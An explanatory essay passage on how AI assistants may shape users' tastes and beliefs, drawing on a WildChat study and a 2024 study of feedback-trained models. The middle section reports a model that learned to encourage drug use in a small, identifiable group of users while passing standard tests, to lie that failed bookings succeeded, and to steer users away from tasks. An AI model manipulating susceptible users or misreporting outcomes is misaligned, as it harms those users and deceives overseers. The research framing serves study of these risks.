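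Qiu and colleagues took their real-world data from WildChat, a year of conversations between about 167,000 users and versions of ChatGPT. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of the three model updates they could test. But over the whole period, variety fell among messages to GPT-4 and rose among messages to GPT-3.5. When they tracked the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. They call the evidence early-stage and say they don't know why the drops occurred. People can also change what they ask a chatbot about without changing their values.

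They suggest that AI companies run randomised trials. For humour, a company could randomly give some users an assistant that favours puns and others one that favours dry remarks, then months later ask both groups to judge jokes written by people. If the first group had come to prefer puns, the company could train a separate reward model on each group's choices and see whether the two models differed.

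### Training that looks for susceptible users

Influence is more worrying when training rewards it directly. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the users wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drug use, and the model learned to give it.

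The model learned this behaviour even when only 2% of users rewarded it. It recognised these users from details of their background and behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed little change, so a developer who relied on average scores could easily have missed the problem.

Attempts to prevent the behaviour only partly worked. Safety data did little to stop the model from encouraging harmful habits, even when it made up 75% of the training data. In a travel-booking setting, the model learned to lie that a failed booking had succeeded. When another model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking model learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

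No real users took part, and the researchers designed the settings so that harmful replies would earn good ratings. The study also doesn't show that the model permanently changed anyone's preferences. But it does show that a model can learn during training to influence people in ways its designers never specified, and to do so selectively. A personalised joke-teller has the same kind of information about its users.

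### What makes an influence legitimate?

People have always learned their tastes from others. Comedians teach audiences what to expect. Carroll and colleagues note that advertising, political campaigns, therapy and education rely on people being open to influence. Recommendation systems are a closer precedent, but whether they create echo chambers remains unsettled in reviews of the research, according to Qiu and colleagues.

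There is some evidence that AI differs from ordinary social influence. When Glickman and Sharot replaced the classifier with people who had learned from the first group's answers, the bias did not grow significantly, and the last group did not become more biased. When they told people that the classifier's answers came from a human, the bias grew less than when they said the answers came from AI. But the experiment doesn't settle how AI compares with mass media, which are not much like a chain of individuals. A television network that commissions more of whatever drew high ratings also exaggerates its audience's tastes.

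If influence is unavoidable, developers need a way to tell good influence from bad. Asking people afterwards isn't enough, because once Bob is a believer, he is glad the system converted him. Asking them beforehand isn't enough either. Suppose Bob hates deadpan comedy, but a few weeks of it would make him a fan. The scores could be exactly the same as in the conspiracy case, yet many people would call this broadening his taste. Carroll and colleagues likewise note that a different story can make the mathematics in their examples look benign.

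The difference must therefore lie partly in how the change happens. It seems to matter whether Bob asked for an introduction to deadpan, whether he could easily stop, and whether the assistant chose it to interest him or because fans of deadpan give higher ratings. Telling users about the influence respects them more than hiding it, but the warnings in the writing experiments didn't weaken the influence. A company that wants to avoid shaping its users' sense of humour would also have to change which jokes the assistant tells, for instance by having it offer several styles and keep offering them all after a user laughs at one.
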